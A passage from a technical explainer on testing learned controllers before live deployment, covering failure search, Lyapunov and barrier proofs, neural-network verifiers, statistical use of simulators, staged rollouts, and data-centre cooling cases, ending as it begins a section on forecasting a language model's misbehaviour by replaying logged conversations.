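The rest become regression tests, which the team runs again after each change to the controller. Each test should store the starting state and the disturbances as well as the seed, because the same seed may produce different disturbances after the simulator changes. Passing an exact replay is weak evidence that the problem is fixed. The new controller may act slightly earlier, so that the original gust arrives at a harmless moment, but a gust half a second later would still cause a failure. The team should therefore vary the timing and strength of the disturbances, or start a new search from the old failure. If developers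 also train on the stored failures, they should reserve some for testing.

A new controller can also fail where the old one did not. To find such cases, Lee and colleagues ran two simulators side by side, one with ACAS X and one with its predecessor, TCAS, and rewarded the adversary when one system failed and the other stayed safe. They searched 2,700 encounters in each direction and kept the ten best runs from each encounter. ACAS X had a near-collision where TCAS did not in 28 of the 27,000 runs, from 10 starting situations. With the roles reversed, the search found 39 such runs from 22 starting situations. In some cases where only ACAS X failed, TCAS had warned the pilots earlier. ACAS X tends to warn later to avoid unnecessary alerts. The search gave its developers a specific weakness to examine that was not visible in its lower overall collision rate.

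## Proving stability and safety mathematically

A search for rare failures can run millions of simulations and still miss a failure. A mathematical proof covers every starting state in a region, but it requires equations that describe the plant.

### Certificates for stability and safety

Checking stability directly would mean following infinitely many runs forever. Engineers avoid this with a Lyapunov function V, an energy-like quantity that they can check one step at a time. Let the target be x = 0, and let x′ be the state one step after x with the controller running. V must be continuous and satisfy

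V(0) = 0

V(x) > 0 for every other x

V(x′) < V(x) for every x ≠ 0 in some region X

As long as the state stays in X, V keeps falling and the state approaches the target. But the state could leave X at a point where V is low. Engineers therefore pick a level c below the value of V at every point outside X that the state could reach in one step from X. From a state in X with V(x) < c, the system cannot leave X, because leaving would require V to rise. All such states belong to the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system returns to its target. The full region may be larger.

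A barrier certificate proves safety instead. It is a function B with

B(x) ≤ 0 at every permitted starting state

B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state

B(x′) ≤ 0 whenever B(x) ≤ 0

A run that starts with B at or below zero can then never reach an unsafe state. This does not guarantee that the run reaches the target, so a controller that leaves the cart still and the pole hanging could pass.

Another way to prove safety is to compute reachable sets. The evaluator begins with the set of permitted starting states and works out every state the plant could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. If none of the first 100 sets contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe for 100 steps. The exact sets usually have complicated shapes, so software encloses them in simpler, larger ones. If a larger set contains no unsafe states, neither does the exact set inside it, but if it does contain one,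 the result is inconclusive.

### A proof by hand

Take a plant with one state that drifts away from zero, x′ = 1.2x + u, and the controller u = −tanh(x). The function tanh(x) is close to x when x is small and levels off at 1, like a motor at full power. With V = x²,

V(x′) − V(x) = (1.2x − tanh x)² − x² = (0.2x − tanh x)(2.2x − tanh x)

For positive x, tanh x is smaller than x, so the second factor is positive. V therefore falls wherever tanh x exceeds 0.2x, which is true up to about x = 5.0. The same holds for negative x. At 5.0 the plant drifts outwards by 0.2 × 5 = 1 per step, the most the controller can cancel. From x = 4 the state moves to 3.80, 3.56 and 3.28, and is within 0.1 of zero after ten steps.

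If the true coefficient is 1.3, V falls only up to about x = 3.3. A run from x = 4, well inside the certified range, goes to 4.20, 4.46 and 4.80 and never comes back. An 8% error in one coefficient has cut the range by a third, even though the algebra was correct for the modelled plant.

A robust proof allows for error in the coefficient. If the evaluator knows only that the coefficient lies between 1.1 and 1.3, V has to fall for every value in between. For a given x, the next state changes linearly with the coefficient, so checking the two ends is enough. The certified range is then 3.3 on either side, and it holds even if the coefficient changes from step to step.

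Disturbances also weaken the result by narrowing the range of states in which V is certain to fall. If a gust can shift the state by up to 0.1 in either direction at each step, and the coefficient is 1.2, that range runs from 0.13 to 4.5 away from zero. The controller can bring the state to within 0.13 of the target, but it isn't guaranteed to bring it any closer.

The same plant has a simple barrier certificate, B = x² − 16. It shows that a run starting within 4 of zero stays within 4, because the worst case, a start at 4, moves to 3.80. With a coefficient of 1.3, that certificate fails, but B = x² − 9 still works because 3 moves to 2.90.

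### How software checks a neural network

A controller with hundreds of weights has no convenient factorisation, so software instead searches for a state that violates one of the conditions. If it proves that X contains no such state, the conditions hold throughout X.

One approach is bound propagation. The verifier takes a box of states, with a lower and an upper limit for each variable, and computes limits on the output of each layer of the network in turn. If the upper limit on V(x′) − V(x) is below zero, V falls everywhere in the box. If not, the verifier can use a method called branch and bound, which splits the box and repeats the check on the smaller pieces, where the limits tend to be tighter.

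In the example, the verifier has to show that tanh x − 0.2x is positive. For x between 1 and 4, tanh x is at least 0.76 and 0.2x is at most 0.8, so the lower limit is −0.04 and the test is inconclusive. Splitting the range at 2.5 gives lower limits of 0.26 and 0.19, which proves the expression is positive on both halves. The verifier cannot prove this for a box from 4.9 to 5.1, because the expression is negative at x = 5.1.

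Simple limits can also be far too loose. If x is between −1 and 1, the next state, 1.2x − tanh x, is between −0.44 and 0.44. But combining the separate limits on 1.2x (±1.2) and tanh x (±0.76) gives ±1.96, because the calculation ignores that both terms contain the same x. Linear bound propagation avoids much of this looseness by using straight-line functions of x as limits instead of fixed numbers. For x between 0 and 1, tanh x lies between 0.76x and x, so the next state lies between 0.2x and 0.44x, which gives the correct upper limit.

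The way the engineer writes the condition also affects whether it can be proved. In an example from *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026), one version of a formula gives limits of −5.75 and 1.5, while an algebraically equivalent version gives limits of −5 and 0. Only the second version proves that the quantity is never positive.

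Another approach uses constraint solvers. Many networks consist of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. A mixed-integer solver assigns a 0-or-1 variable to each neuron that could do either, then looks for the combination that makes V rise the most. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers search for a state that satisfies a logical formula, in this case one stating that a condition fails. They can handle functions such as sine and tanh, but only in a bounded region. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) point out in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* that no algorithm can settle every such question over an unbounded region.

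All these methods have trouble close to the target, where V(x′) − V(x) approaches zero. In the example, any box that touches x = 0 has a lower limit slightly below zero, however small the box. Hu and colleagues analyze a small ball around the target separately, using a linear approximation of the system. In the example, that approximation is x′ = 0.2x, so x shrinks at every step. Without such an analysis, the proof shows at most that the state gets close to the target.

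### Proposing and repairing a certificate

Someone has to find V in the first place, and usually this is a job for training. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, train a controller and a neural V together:

1. The controller learns to imitate a standard linear controller, because training from random weights often fails.
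2. V learns to satisfy the conditions for that controller.
3. Both train together. Every ten rounds, a fast gradient search looks for states where V rises and adds them to the training data.
4. A mixed-integer solver checks the whole region, cell by cell. If it finds violations, they go into the training data and step 3 starts again.

The gradient search is quick but can only find counterexamples. The solver is slower and can also show that there are none.

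An evaluator checking a finished controller can use the same loop but let only V change, because earlier tests no longer apply if the controller changes too. Failing to find a V is not evidence of instability. For example, V = x² fails on a stable plant whose state moves away from the target before returning, but another V may work.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli compared several designs for V. Some are by construction positive everywhere except at the target, so only the decrease has to be proved. They tested the designs on an inverted pendulum and on a vehicle following a circular path, each with two state variables. The controllers had just 177 parameters. After certifying the region used in training, they extended it ring by ring until a check failed. The table gives the average area of the final certified region over five training runs.

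| Form of V | Pendulum | Path following |
|---|---|---|
| PLNet, a network held between two quadratic limits | 821 | 24 |
| Ordinary network | 194 | 16 |
| Quadratic formula | 324 | 56 |

The structured network gave by far the largest region for the pendulum, but a simple quadratic formula did better on the vehicle. The simple formula is worth trying first, since it also needed only one round of checking every time.

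These plants are easy to control. The pendulum's motor can exert about eight times the torque needed to hold the pendulum against gravity at any angle. The proofs also exclude a small neighbourhood of the target and apply to equations that model the plant's motion in steps of 0.05 seconds. Real pendulums move continuously, and the proofs do not account for the error in this approximation.

### The verification competitions

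An annual competition compares verifiers on the same problems and hardware. In 2025, α,β-CROWN placed first among seven ranked tools, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). α,β-CROWN combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. Its developers said a new technique had more than halved the time needed to verify neural Lyapunov functions.

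α,β-CROWN won again the following year, among thirteen tools, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. One of the benchmarks, LSNC-ReLU, is about Lyapunov stability. It concerns a four-rotor drone confined to a vertical plane, with six state variables. The benchmark poses 80 problems, and each asks whether the Lyapunov conditions hold in a ring of states where V lies between two random values. The time limits came to about half a minute per problem.

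| Tool | Rings proved | Counterexamples found | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Vibecheck | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| NNV | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Two tools perform very well on this benchmark, while two others that do well on many other benchmarks could find counterexamples here but no proofs. The choice of verifier can therefore determine whether a user gets a certificate.

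The 68 proofs don't show that the drone is stable. A run that descends through a proved ring may still get stuck closer to the target, so a stability certificate needs a proof for every ring down to the target. The benchmark also replaces the drone's equations with a small neural network trained to approximate them, so that the verifiers only have to handle ReLU neurons. The conclusion applies to a real drone only if it holds despite both the network's error in approximating the equations and the equations' error in describing the drone.

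The cersyve benchmark tests safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. A certificate is valid only if the system stays within its limits from every state the certificate marks as safe. Three tools solved all 12 problems. Six of the certificates were invalid, so training alone evidently does not guarantee a valid one.

Verifiers now solve older problems much faster than they once did. ACAS Xu, a relative of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X, uses 45 networks of 300 neurons each. Checking one property of one network originally took seconds to days, and some checks never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. However, these properties concern only the network's advice in a given situation, so proving them does not show that two aircraft following the advice will stay apart.

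Verifiers can have bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. Even so, one tool had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and another had 58. α,β-CROWN had one. Vibecheck had none, although its developers had an AI coding tool write it in two months. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so nobody notices if every tool wrongly reports a proof. Some benchmarks therefore contain deliberately hidden counterexamples. In the longer term, the organisers want each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Until then, an evaluator can at least run two unrelated verifiers.

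### Ten state variables, and the limits of size

Harapanahalli and colleagues certified a larger system, a drone model with ten state variables, using contraction. A closed loop is contracting if any two of its runs get closer together over time:

d(t) ≤ e^(−ct)·d(0)

Here d is a specially chosen distance between the two runs, and c is the rate. If one of the runs is a planned flight path, the drone converges to it. Training optimises the controller and the distance together, and the loss reaches zero only when bound propagation has proved contraction over the whole region. The team started with a small region and enlarged it step by step until it covered tilts up to 22.5 degrees and speeds up to 5 metres per second in each direction. Training took 644 seconds on one desktop computer.

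At the certified rate of 0.1 per second, d halves about every seven seconds. But d can differ from ordinary distance by a factor of up to about seven, depending on the direction. The proof therefore doesn't rule out the drone moving further from its path at first, in ordinary distance, and guarantees that its error will be smaller than at the start only after about 20 seconds.

The proof also does not show that the drone stays in the certified region. In the team's simulations, some runs left the region and came back, which is encouraging, but the proof does not cover this. The controller's commands also have no limits. This is a serious omission, because in the hand-worked example the certified range ends at 5.0 only because the action is limited. With u = −x and no limit, V would fall from every starting state.

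| Work | State variables | What the proof shows | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | 2 | V falls outside a small ball around the target | About 3 to 4 minutes, including training, for the structured network |
| cersyve benchmark | 2 to 6 | The system stays within its limits | Under 2 minutes allowed per problem |
| LSNC-ReLU benchmark | 6 | The Lyapunov conditions hold in a ring | About half a minute allowed per problem |
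| Harapanahalli and colleagues | 10 | Runs converge while they remain in the region | About 11 minutes, including training |

The computation grows quickly with the number of state variables. Dividing each variable's range into ten parts gives 100 boxes for two variables and ten billion for ten. Harapanahalli and colleagues kept the number to 100 by dividing only the two tilt angles. For each box, they still had to test 2ⁿ extreme cases for n state variables, which is 1,024 cases for ten variables and about a billion for thirty.

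Controllers that use cameras are harder still to verify, because a proof about the closed loop needs an equation for what the camera will see. The competition includes a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from images. Its developers replaced the camera with a network that generates an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent everything else in the scene. This reduces the input to four numbers, and nine tools solved all 60 problems. The result covers only images that the network can generate, so it excludes a puddle on the taxiway if the network never generates one.

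### Bad runs that a high average hides

Even on small systems, proof can find problems that tests of average return miss. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) found that controllers with a high mean return on simple reinforcement-learning benchmarks still had many persistent bad trajectories, which are runs that keep earning little and never recover. Simpler controllers had more of them. The team used computer-assisted proofs to establish that such runs really exist and that some repeat the same cycle forever.

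This can happen with the one-state plant. Suppose it has mechanical stops at −6 and 6, and that test runs start at random between −5.05 and 5.05. About 99% of the runs reach the target. The rest drift outwards until they hit a stop and stay there, even though the controller pushes inwards at full power. If a run scores 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise, the average score is about 0.99, and a test of 100 runs may well include no failures.

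The problem is hard to see in a short run, even from a bad starting state. From x = 5.02, for example, the state reaches only 5.13 after ten steps. Checking V reveals the problem immediately, because V increases in the first step.

Evaluators should therefore verify even a simple controller rather than rely on its simplicity alone as evidence that it is stable and safe. Small controllers are also easier to verify.

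### Probabilistic certificates

Many plants are too complex for a full proof but can still be simulated. Sampled runs can then support a weaker claim. The evaluator fixes the controller and V, draws N starting states at random, and checks that V falls at every step of every run. If all N runs pass, the evaluator can say with confidence 1 − δ that a new run has a probability below ε of violating the condition, provided that

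N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)) ≈ ln(1/δ)/ε

This is the calculation behind the rule of three. For ε = 0.001 and 95% confidence, N is 2,995, regardless of how many state variables the plant has.

The runs must not be the ones that were used to fit V. If they are, N has to grow with the number d of adjustable parameters in V. When the fitting is a convex problem, meaning that it has no false optima to get stuck in, it is enough to have

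N ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/δ) + d)

With two state variables, a quadratic V has three parameters and needs about 12,000 runs for the same ε and δ. With ten state variables, it has 55 parameters and needs about 116,000. Fitting a neural V is not a convex problem, so this formula doesn't cover it. The simple solution is to fit V on one set of runs and test it on 2,995 new ones.

Sampling single states supports a much weaker claim than sampling whole runs, though simulating one step takes less computation than simulating 500. If V rises in 0.1% of states and a run passes through 500 states, as many as half of all runs could include a state where V rises.

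Some verifiers also offer probabilistic guarantees. NNV has a method based on conformal prediction, which uses the errors on sampled cases to set limits for new ones. Ladner and colleagues note that this method scales better to large networks but that its guarantees are only probabilistic.

A probabilistic certificate lacks the main advantage of a proof, which is coverage of every state. It cannot rule out failures rarer than ε, and it holds only if future starting states and disturbances follow the same distribution as the samples. Counting unsafe runs would give the same bound on the failure rate, but V also helps detect runs that are heading toward failure but have not failed when the test ends, like the one at 5.13.

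### Are the assumptions the hard part?

Sceptics can accept the mathematics and still object that the real difficulty is in the assumptions. The examples in earlier sections support this objection. The models of DIII-D left out the beam fault, and the simulator in which a robot learned to flip the drawer got the arm's movements slightly wrong. A proof about either model would have contained the same omission or error. It might even have done harm if people had mistaken it for a proof about the machine itself.

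Robust proofs answer part of this objection. Hu and colleagues fit the plant's equations to logged data, then derive conditions under which V falls for every model consistent with the data and an assumed limit on the noise. This replaces a guess about the model error with a calculation. But the method requires a list of mathematical terms that includes every term in the true equations. The list can include extra terms, but a missing one invalidates the proof. For the actuator whose benefit was u − u², a list with only a constant and u would have omitted u² and repeated the mistake of the straight lines.

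The log must also be varied enough. Suppose the old controller of the one-state plant always applied u = −0.5x. Every logged step satisfies x′ = 0.7x. These data fit the true equation, x′ = 1.2x + u, but they fit equally well a plant that is stable by itself and has an actuator that does nothing. Hu and colleagues rule out this ambiguity with a condition on the data that an evaluator can check before fitting anything.

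The better argument for proof is that it turns a vague worry about the model into specific, testable assumptions. The robust proof for the one-state plant assumes that the coefficient lies between 1.1 and 1.3. The coefficient can be calculated from any logged step with x ≠ 0 as (x′ − u)/x, so if the measurements are accurate, a single result of 1.35 refutes the assumption. When a simulator predicts the wrong success rate, the error seldom shows which number in the simulator is wrong.

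The certificate can also reveal a false assumption while the controller is running, when there may still be time to switch to a fallback controller. If the true coefficient is 1.3 and a run starts at x = 4, V rises from 16 to 17.6 in one step instead of falling to 14.4, as the proof for 1.2 implies it should.

Whether a proof is worth the effort depends mainly on the system being controlled. For a machine with few state variables, well-understood physics and measurable error bounds, skipping the proof is hard to justify, because verification now takes minutes and can expose bad runs that thousands of tests miss. For a robot that handles soft objects by camera, most of the work would go into an equation for the scene that nobody could defend as accurate. An evaluator can still prove a narrower property of that robot, such as that its motor commands never exceed a limit, whatever the camera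 shows.

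## Planning the first live runs with the evidence in hand

Offline checks can identify a bad controller, but for most plants they cannot show that a controller is good enough, so the evaluator eventually has to run it on the real machine, usually a few dozen times and with someone ready to take over. The offline results help the evaluator decide which controller to run first, how many runs it needs and how much freedom to give it.

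### The order of checks

The checks that take the least effort should come first, because a controller that fails one may not need the rest. The table gives a reasonable order, and its last column shows which of the four claims each check supports: average return, improvement on the present controller, stability or a low rate of harm.

| Check | Result that stops the process | Claim it supports |
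|---|---|---|
| Logged data | The estimated return is clearly below the present controller's | Average return, improvement |
| Fitted models | The state drifts away or keeps reaching the limits of the data | Average return, improvement |
| Simulator already compared with reality | The controller fails at plausible parameter values | Average return, improvement |
| Repeated training | Many copies fail, and engineers plan to retrain | Average return of future copies |
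| Search for rare failures | A realistic failure that another controller would avoid, or a rate above the limit | Rate of harm |
| Proof | A state in the planned operating range from which the controller fails | Stability, rate of harm |
| Shadow running | Missing signals, late outputs or implausible actions | None directly, but it tests what the other checks assume |
| Test of the fallback | The fallback cannot recover from the edge of the permitted range | Rate of harm |
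| First live runs | Any breach of a safety limit, or results far from the prediction | Average return, improvement; one bad run can refute stability |

An unclear result, such as an estimate from a log that contains few of the actions the new controller would take, should neither end the process nor count as a pass. The evaluator should write down which results would end the process before running the first check, because after months of work it is tempting to explain away a bad result.

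### Why passes do not multiply

Suppose an evaluator initially gives a controller a 20% chance of being dangerous. The controller then passes three checks, each of which misses 10% of dangerous controllers and never rejects a safe one. If the misses are independent, all three checks miss a dangerous controller once in 1,000 cases, and the chance that this one is dangerous falls to about 1 in 4,000.

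But all three checks may depend on the same log. If a condition is missing from that log, fitted Q evaluation, a model ensemble and a simulator calibrated on the log can all be wrong about it. If half of each check's misses come from such a shared gap, a dangerous controller passes all three about 5% of the time, and the chance that this controller is dangerous is about 1 in 80.

A fourth check on the same log would leave that figure almost unchanged, but one with the same miss rate and independent errors, perhaps in a simulator that other people built from other data, would lower it to about 1 in 800. Evaluators rarely know how many misses two checks share, so it is safer to count checks that use the same log or simulator as a single pass. Live runs avoid errors in the log and the simulator, but they can still rely on the same bad definition of success as the earlier checks.

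### Adding simulated runs to live ones

Suppose the budget covers 50 live runs. The simulator can produce thousands more, but its results may be biased. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that uses the live runs to measure this bias and correct for it. The evaluator repeats each of the n live runs in the simulator from the same starting conditions, then simulates N further runs. With Y for a live result and F for a simulated one, the estimate is

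V̂ = average of F over the N further runs + average of (Y − F) over the n pairs

If the controller succeeds in 35 of the 50 live runs and 31 of the 50 matching simulated runs, the simulated success rate is 8 percentage points too low in these paired runs. If the controller also succeeds in 600 of 1,000 further simulated runs, the estimated real success rate is 0.60 + 0.08 = 0.68.

A constant bias cancels out, so a simulator can be wrong on average and still help. It has to be right about which runs go well. The variance of the estimate is

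Var(Y − F)/n + Var(F)/N

with Var(Y − F) = Var(Y) + Var(F) − 2ρ·√(Var(Y)·Var(F))

where ρ is the correlation between live and simulated results over the pairs. Suppose the true success rates are 0.7 in reality and 0.6 in simulation, so that the variances are 0.21 and 0.24. At ρ = 0.7, the 50 pairs and 1,000 further simulations are as informative as 71 live runs. At ρ = 0.3 they are worth only 32, and the evaluator would do better to ignore the simulator. The break-even correlation is about 0.56. Simulating more hardly helps, since even an unlimited number of further runs would only raise the 71 to 77.

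The evaluator can avoid the loss by giving the simulator less weight, replacing F with λF in both parts of the estimate. The best weight is

λ = ρ·√(Var(Y)/Var(F)) / (1 + n/N)

| Paired correlation | Worth in live runs at full weight | Best weight | Worth in live runs at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 71 | 0.62 | 94 |
| 0.3 | 32 | 0.27 | 55 |

The evaluator has to estimate ρ, and 50 pairs give only a rough value. With that many pairs, a measured correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.53.

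This correlation is calculated across individual runs of one policy, whereas the one used to validate simulators is calculated across the average results of several policies. Individual runs are much harder to predict than averages, so a simulator that ranks policies almost perfectly may still add little to the evidence from one policy's live runs.

The method doesn't help much with rare harm either, because 50 live runs will usually include no harmful ones and so can't show whether the simulator's harm rate is accurate.

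### SureSim on a robot arm

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) call their version of this method SureSim in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and generated a 3D model of each from a single photograph. For the further simulations, they used more than 2,100 objects from an existing collection. They tested a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate, and π0, a pretrained model they had fine-tuned on seven objects. Each test used 60 pairs, and the scores included partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp.

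| Test | Paired correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy on other objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, the three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

In the last test, π0's average real score was 0.98, which left almost no variation for the simulator to predict. The method may therefore help least with controllers that nearly always succeed, the ones most likely to reach a live trial.

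According to the variance formula, the 60 pairs in the first test should have given as much precision as more than 100 real trials, a much larger reduction in real trials than 25%. SureSim's intervals are valid for any number of trials and any distribution of scores between 0 and 1. The correction widens the range of values these intervals must allow for, which probably explains most of the difference. Badithela and colleagues also tried control variates, a related method that tunes the simulator's weight, but the resulting intervals seemed to contain the true value less often as they added simulations. They offer a hedged version of SureSim for evaluators who don't know the correlation beforehand, which reserves a quarter of the allowed error for an interval based on real trials alone.

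They took two steps to raise the paired correlation without more real trials. They used the same random seed in simulation and in the real trials, because a policy that draws random numbers may otherwise act differently from the same start. They also simulated 20 starting positions within a 2 cm square around each real one and averaged the scores. The average is a better prediction than a single simulated run, whose outcome may depend on a few millimetres. Neither step removes the randomness in the real trial. In Cowling's repeated tests of robot-arm policies, a third of matching runs changed outcome, and no simulator could have predicted those changes.

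SureSim's guarantee also requires the real and the additional objects to come from the same population. The team left out simulated objects with no real counterpart, but π0 still scored 0.82 in simulation on the paired objects and 0.77 on the additional ones. This difference may be chance, but if the additional objects are harder, it directly biases the estimate.

### Choosing which controller to run next

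When several controllers pass the checks, live runs can also help choose among them. In *Active Offline Policy Selection*, Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues (2021) estimate each policy's performance from logged data, then update the estimate with live results. Suppose the estimates from the log are 80 points for policy A and 65 for policy B, each with a standard deviation of 10, and a single live run has a standard deviation of 20. If four live runs of A average 60, they count as much as the log, and A's estimate becomes 70 with a standard deviation of about 7. Policy B has no live runs yet.

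The next run goes to the policy with the highest optimistic score, such as the estimate plus two standard deviations. This gives 84 for A and 85 for B, so B runs next even though A has the higher estimate.

The method also assumes that policies that take similar actions earn similar returns. It measures similarity by comparing the actions two policies would take in the same logged states, and it uses each live result to update the estimates for similar policies as well. In one set of simulated robot tasks, increasing the number of candidates from 25 to 200 had little effect on the method's performance, but running every candidate equally often became much less effective. In those tasks, fewer than 100 runs cut regret to less than half of what it was when the policy was chosen from logged data alone.

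Active selection gained less on a real robot that stacks objects, because the logged data already gave a very good ranking of the policies. It overtook that ranking within 200 evaluations, but each evaluation took five stacking runs, so the total could still be several hundred runs. If the estimates from logged data are bad, active selection can do worse than it would without them.

An optimistic rule is risky on real hardware because it favours policies that little is known about. Konyushkova and colleagues leave safety to a separate hardware controller that ends unsafe runs. The rule should therefore choose only among candidates that have passed the earlier checks.

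### Stopping early

With an ordinary statistical test, it is a mistake to stop as soon as the answer seems clear, because each look at the data is another chance for a lucky result. Applying a test with a 5% error rate at ten evenly spaced points raises the overall error rate to about 19%.

A sequential test allows for repeated checks of the results, and it can be built as a bet. Suppose the present controller succeeds in 70% of runs and the new one must beat that. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 0.9/0.7 after each success and by 0.1/0.3 after each failure. If the new controller's true success rate is 70% or less, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check after every run and declare an improvement, with 95% confidence, once the stake reaches 20.

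Reaching 20 takes 12 successes in a row, and each failure adds four or five to the number of successes needed. A controller with a true success rate of 90% needs about 27 runs on average. A controller with a rate of 75% is better than the present one but has only about a one-in-six chance of ever passing, because the multipliers suit a rate near 90%. The plan therefore also needs a maximum number of runs.

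SureSim's intervals use the same idea and exclude a possible average once a bet against it has grown large enough. Badithela and colleagues also cite sequential tests that compare two robot policies with fewer real runs and remain valid whenever the evaluator stops. A breach of a safety limit should end the trial at once, regardless of how much the bet has grown.

### A staged start

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends first running a new policy in shadow mode, where it receives live measurements and records what it would do while the current controller keeps running the system. Next, the new policy controls a small part of the system within guardrails. Engineers deploy it fully only after they have tested the monitoring and the procedure for switching back to the old controller.

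Shadow mode can catch a sensor with the wrong units, a missing signal or a late output, but it can't verify closed-loop performance, because the plant responds only to the old controller. This limits the plan in *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres, to use shadow mode so that operators can verify performance without any risk.

In the earlier one-state plant, x′ = 1.2x + u, suppose an old controller u = −x keeps x within 0.01 of zero. A new controller u = −0.1x would propose actions within 0.009 of the old one's at every step, so the shadow record would show close agreement. If the new controller were then used to run the plant, x would grow by 10% per step.

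The learned controller should therefore first take real control in a range from which the old controller can recover. The plan in *LC-Opt* is to begin with supervised control of non-critical equipment. Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, instead let the learner choose only among controllers that engineers have already certified as stable. So far they have tried this on a simulated drone. Their theorem gives each controller its own Lyapunov function, but switching rapidly between stable controllers can still make the system unstable.

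The same danger applies to the switch between the new controller and its fallback. Setting a minimum time between switches helps, as does letting only a person hand control back to the new policy. The switch must also act early enough for the fallback to take effect before the limit is reached. If a room can warm by half a degree per minute and the fallback needs ten minutes to take effect, the switch has to act at least five degrees below the limit. Engineers should test this with deliberate handovers near the edge of the permitted range, because handovers in calm conditions reveal little about how the fallback will perform there.

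Before the first run, the team should also set rules for widening the controller's range. For example, the new controller might stay within one degree of the old one's settings until it has completed 300 runs without a breach. If the runs are independent, the rule of three then puts the breach rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. The controller could then move to two degrees and start a new count, because runs in the narrow range are weak evidence of safety in the wider one. It would go back a stage after a breach, a software change or major maintenance.

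### Cooling data centres and buildings

Public records of such stages are rare. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, finds that evidence from deployment of learned cooling control has not kept pace with the algorithms. The best-known case is Google's. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) says the system began in 2016 by giving advice, which operators checked and carried out themselves. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports cooling energy savings of around 40% at this stage.

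Operators found that carrying out the system's advice took too much effort, so Google let it set the cooling directly, every five minutes. Google restricted the system to a narrow operating range and accepted smaller savings in return. The local control system checked every action against its own limits. A breach triggered an automatic switch to a neutral state, and operators could return to the old rules at any time. Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12% to about 30%.

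These are Google's own figures, and they compare the system with performance before AI control, so changes in weather or equipment may account for part of the gain. Google planned to widen the range "as the technology matures", which is too vague to serve as a preset rule. Rawat does not count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning because it may have used predictive control instead.

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the Google system to two large buildings and ran a more careful comparison. They had no accurate simulator, and their logs covered less than a year of operation by a rule-based controller that repeated many of the same actions. The first models fitted to these logs predicted well without using the actions at all.

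The team caught this with what they called model unit tests. Each test changed one action, such as the number of chillers running, and checked whether the predicted energy use changed as engineers expected. The average error over these tests became the main criterion for deploying a new model. Choosing the model's inputs by hand fixed much of the problem. For some relationships, the team also had to train only on data from the new controller's runs, although the old controller had supplied about ten times as much.

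The new controller could send recommendations at any time, but the building acted on them only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the old rules automatically if the new controller broke a constraint by more than the tolerated amount or failed to produce an action. Either company could also switch the new controller off by hand, and it then stayed off until an operator turned it on again.

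The two controllers ran on alternate days for three months at each building. The team discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling demand. The new controller used 9% less energy in one building and 13% less in the other, and it stayed within the comfort and equipment limits about as often as the old one. This is good evidence that the new controller is better, especially because engineers had tuned the old one beforehand. But the team retrained the model every day, so the result applies to the training procedure more than to any one policy.

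The new controller had also learned to compensate for sensors that disagreed. If a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main one, the controller set that chiller to 47°F to get the permitted 45°F. If a technician then corrects the chiller's sensor, the same setting produces water 2°F too warm until the model learns that the offset is gone. This is a reason to return to an earlier stage of testing after maintenance.

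Both comparisons took place between the hot and cold seasons, and the savings were smaller when the weather was hot and demand was high. The building managers would have been wise to treat the first heatwave as a new stage, with the same narrow range and close supervision as on the first day.

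## Forecasting a language model's behaviour by replaying past conversations

A company about to replace one chatbot model with another can test the new one on old conversations. The new model answers the users' logged messages, and no user sees the answers. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses this method to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release.

### A language model as a policy

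A language model that answers users is a policy in the sense used so far. The state is the conversation up to now, including results from tools such as a web browser, and the action is the next response. The user and the tools are the plant, because they react to the response and produce the next state. Training also includes reinforcement learning. OpenAI explains in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with a new model, that it uses reinforcement learning to train its models to reason before they answer.

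Replay is a relative of off-policy evaluation, with the older model as the behaviour policy. One difference makes replay easier. The evaluator does not have to infer the quality of the new model's response from the old model's, because the new model writes its own and a grader can judge the text directly. Let h be a logged conversation up to a user's message, y the new model's response, and g(h,y) a grade that is 1 if the response shows a certain kind of misbehaviour and 0 if not. Then

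forecast rate = average of g(h,y) over the logged conversations

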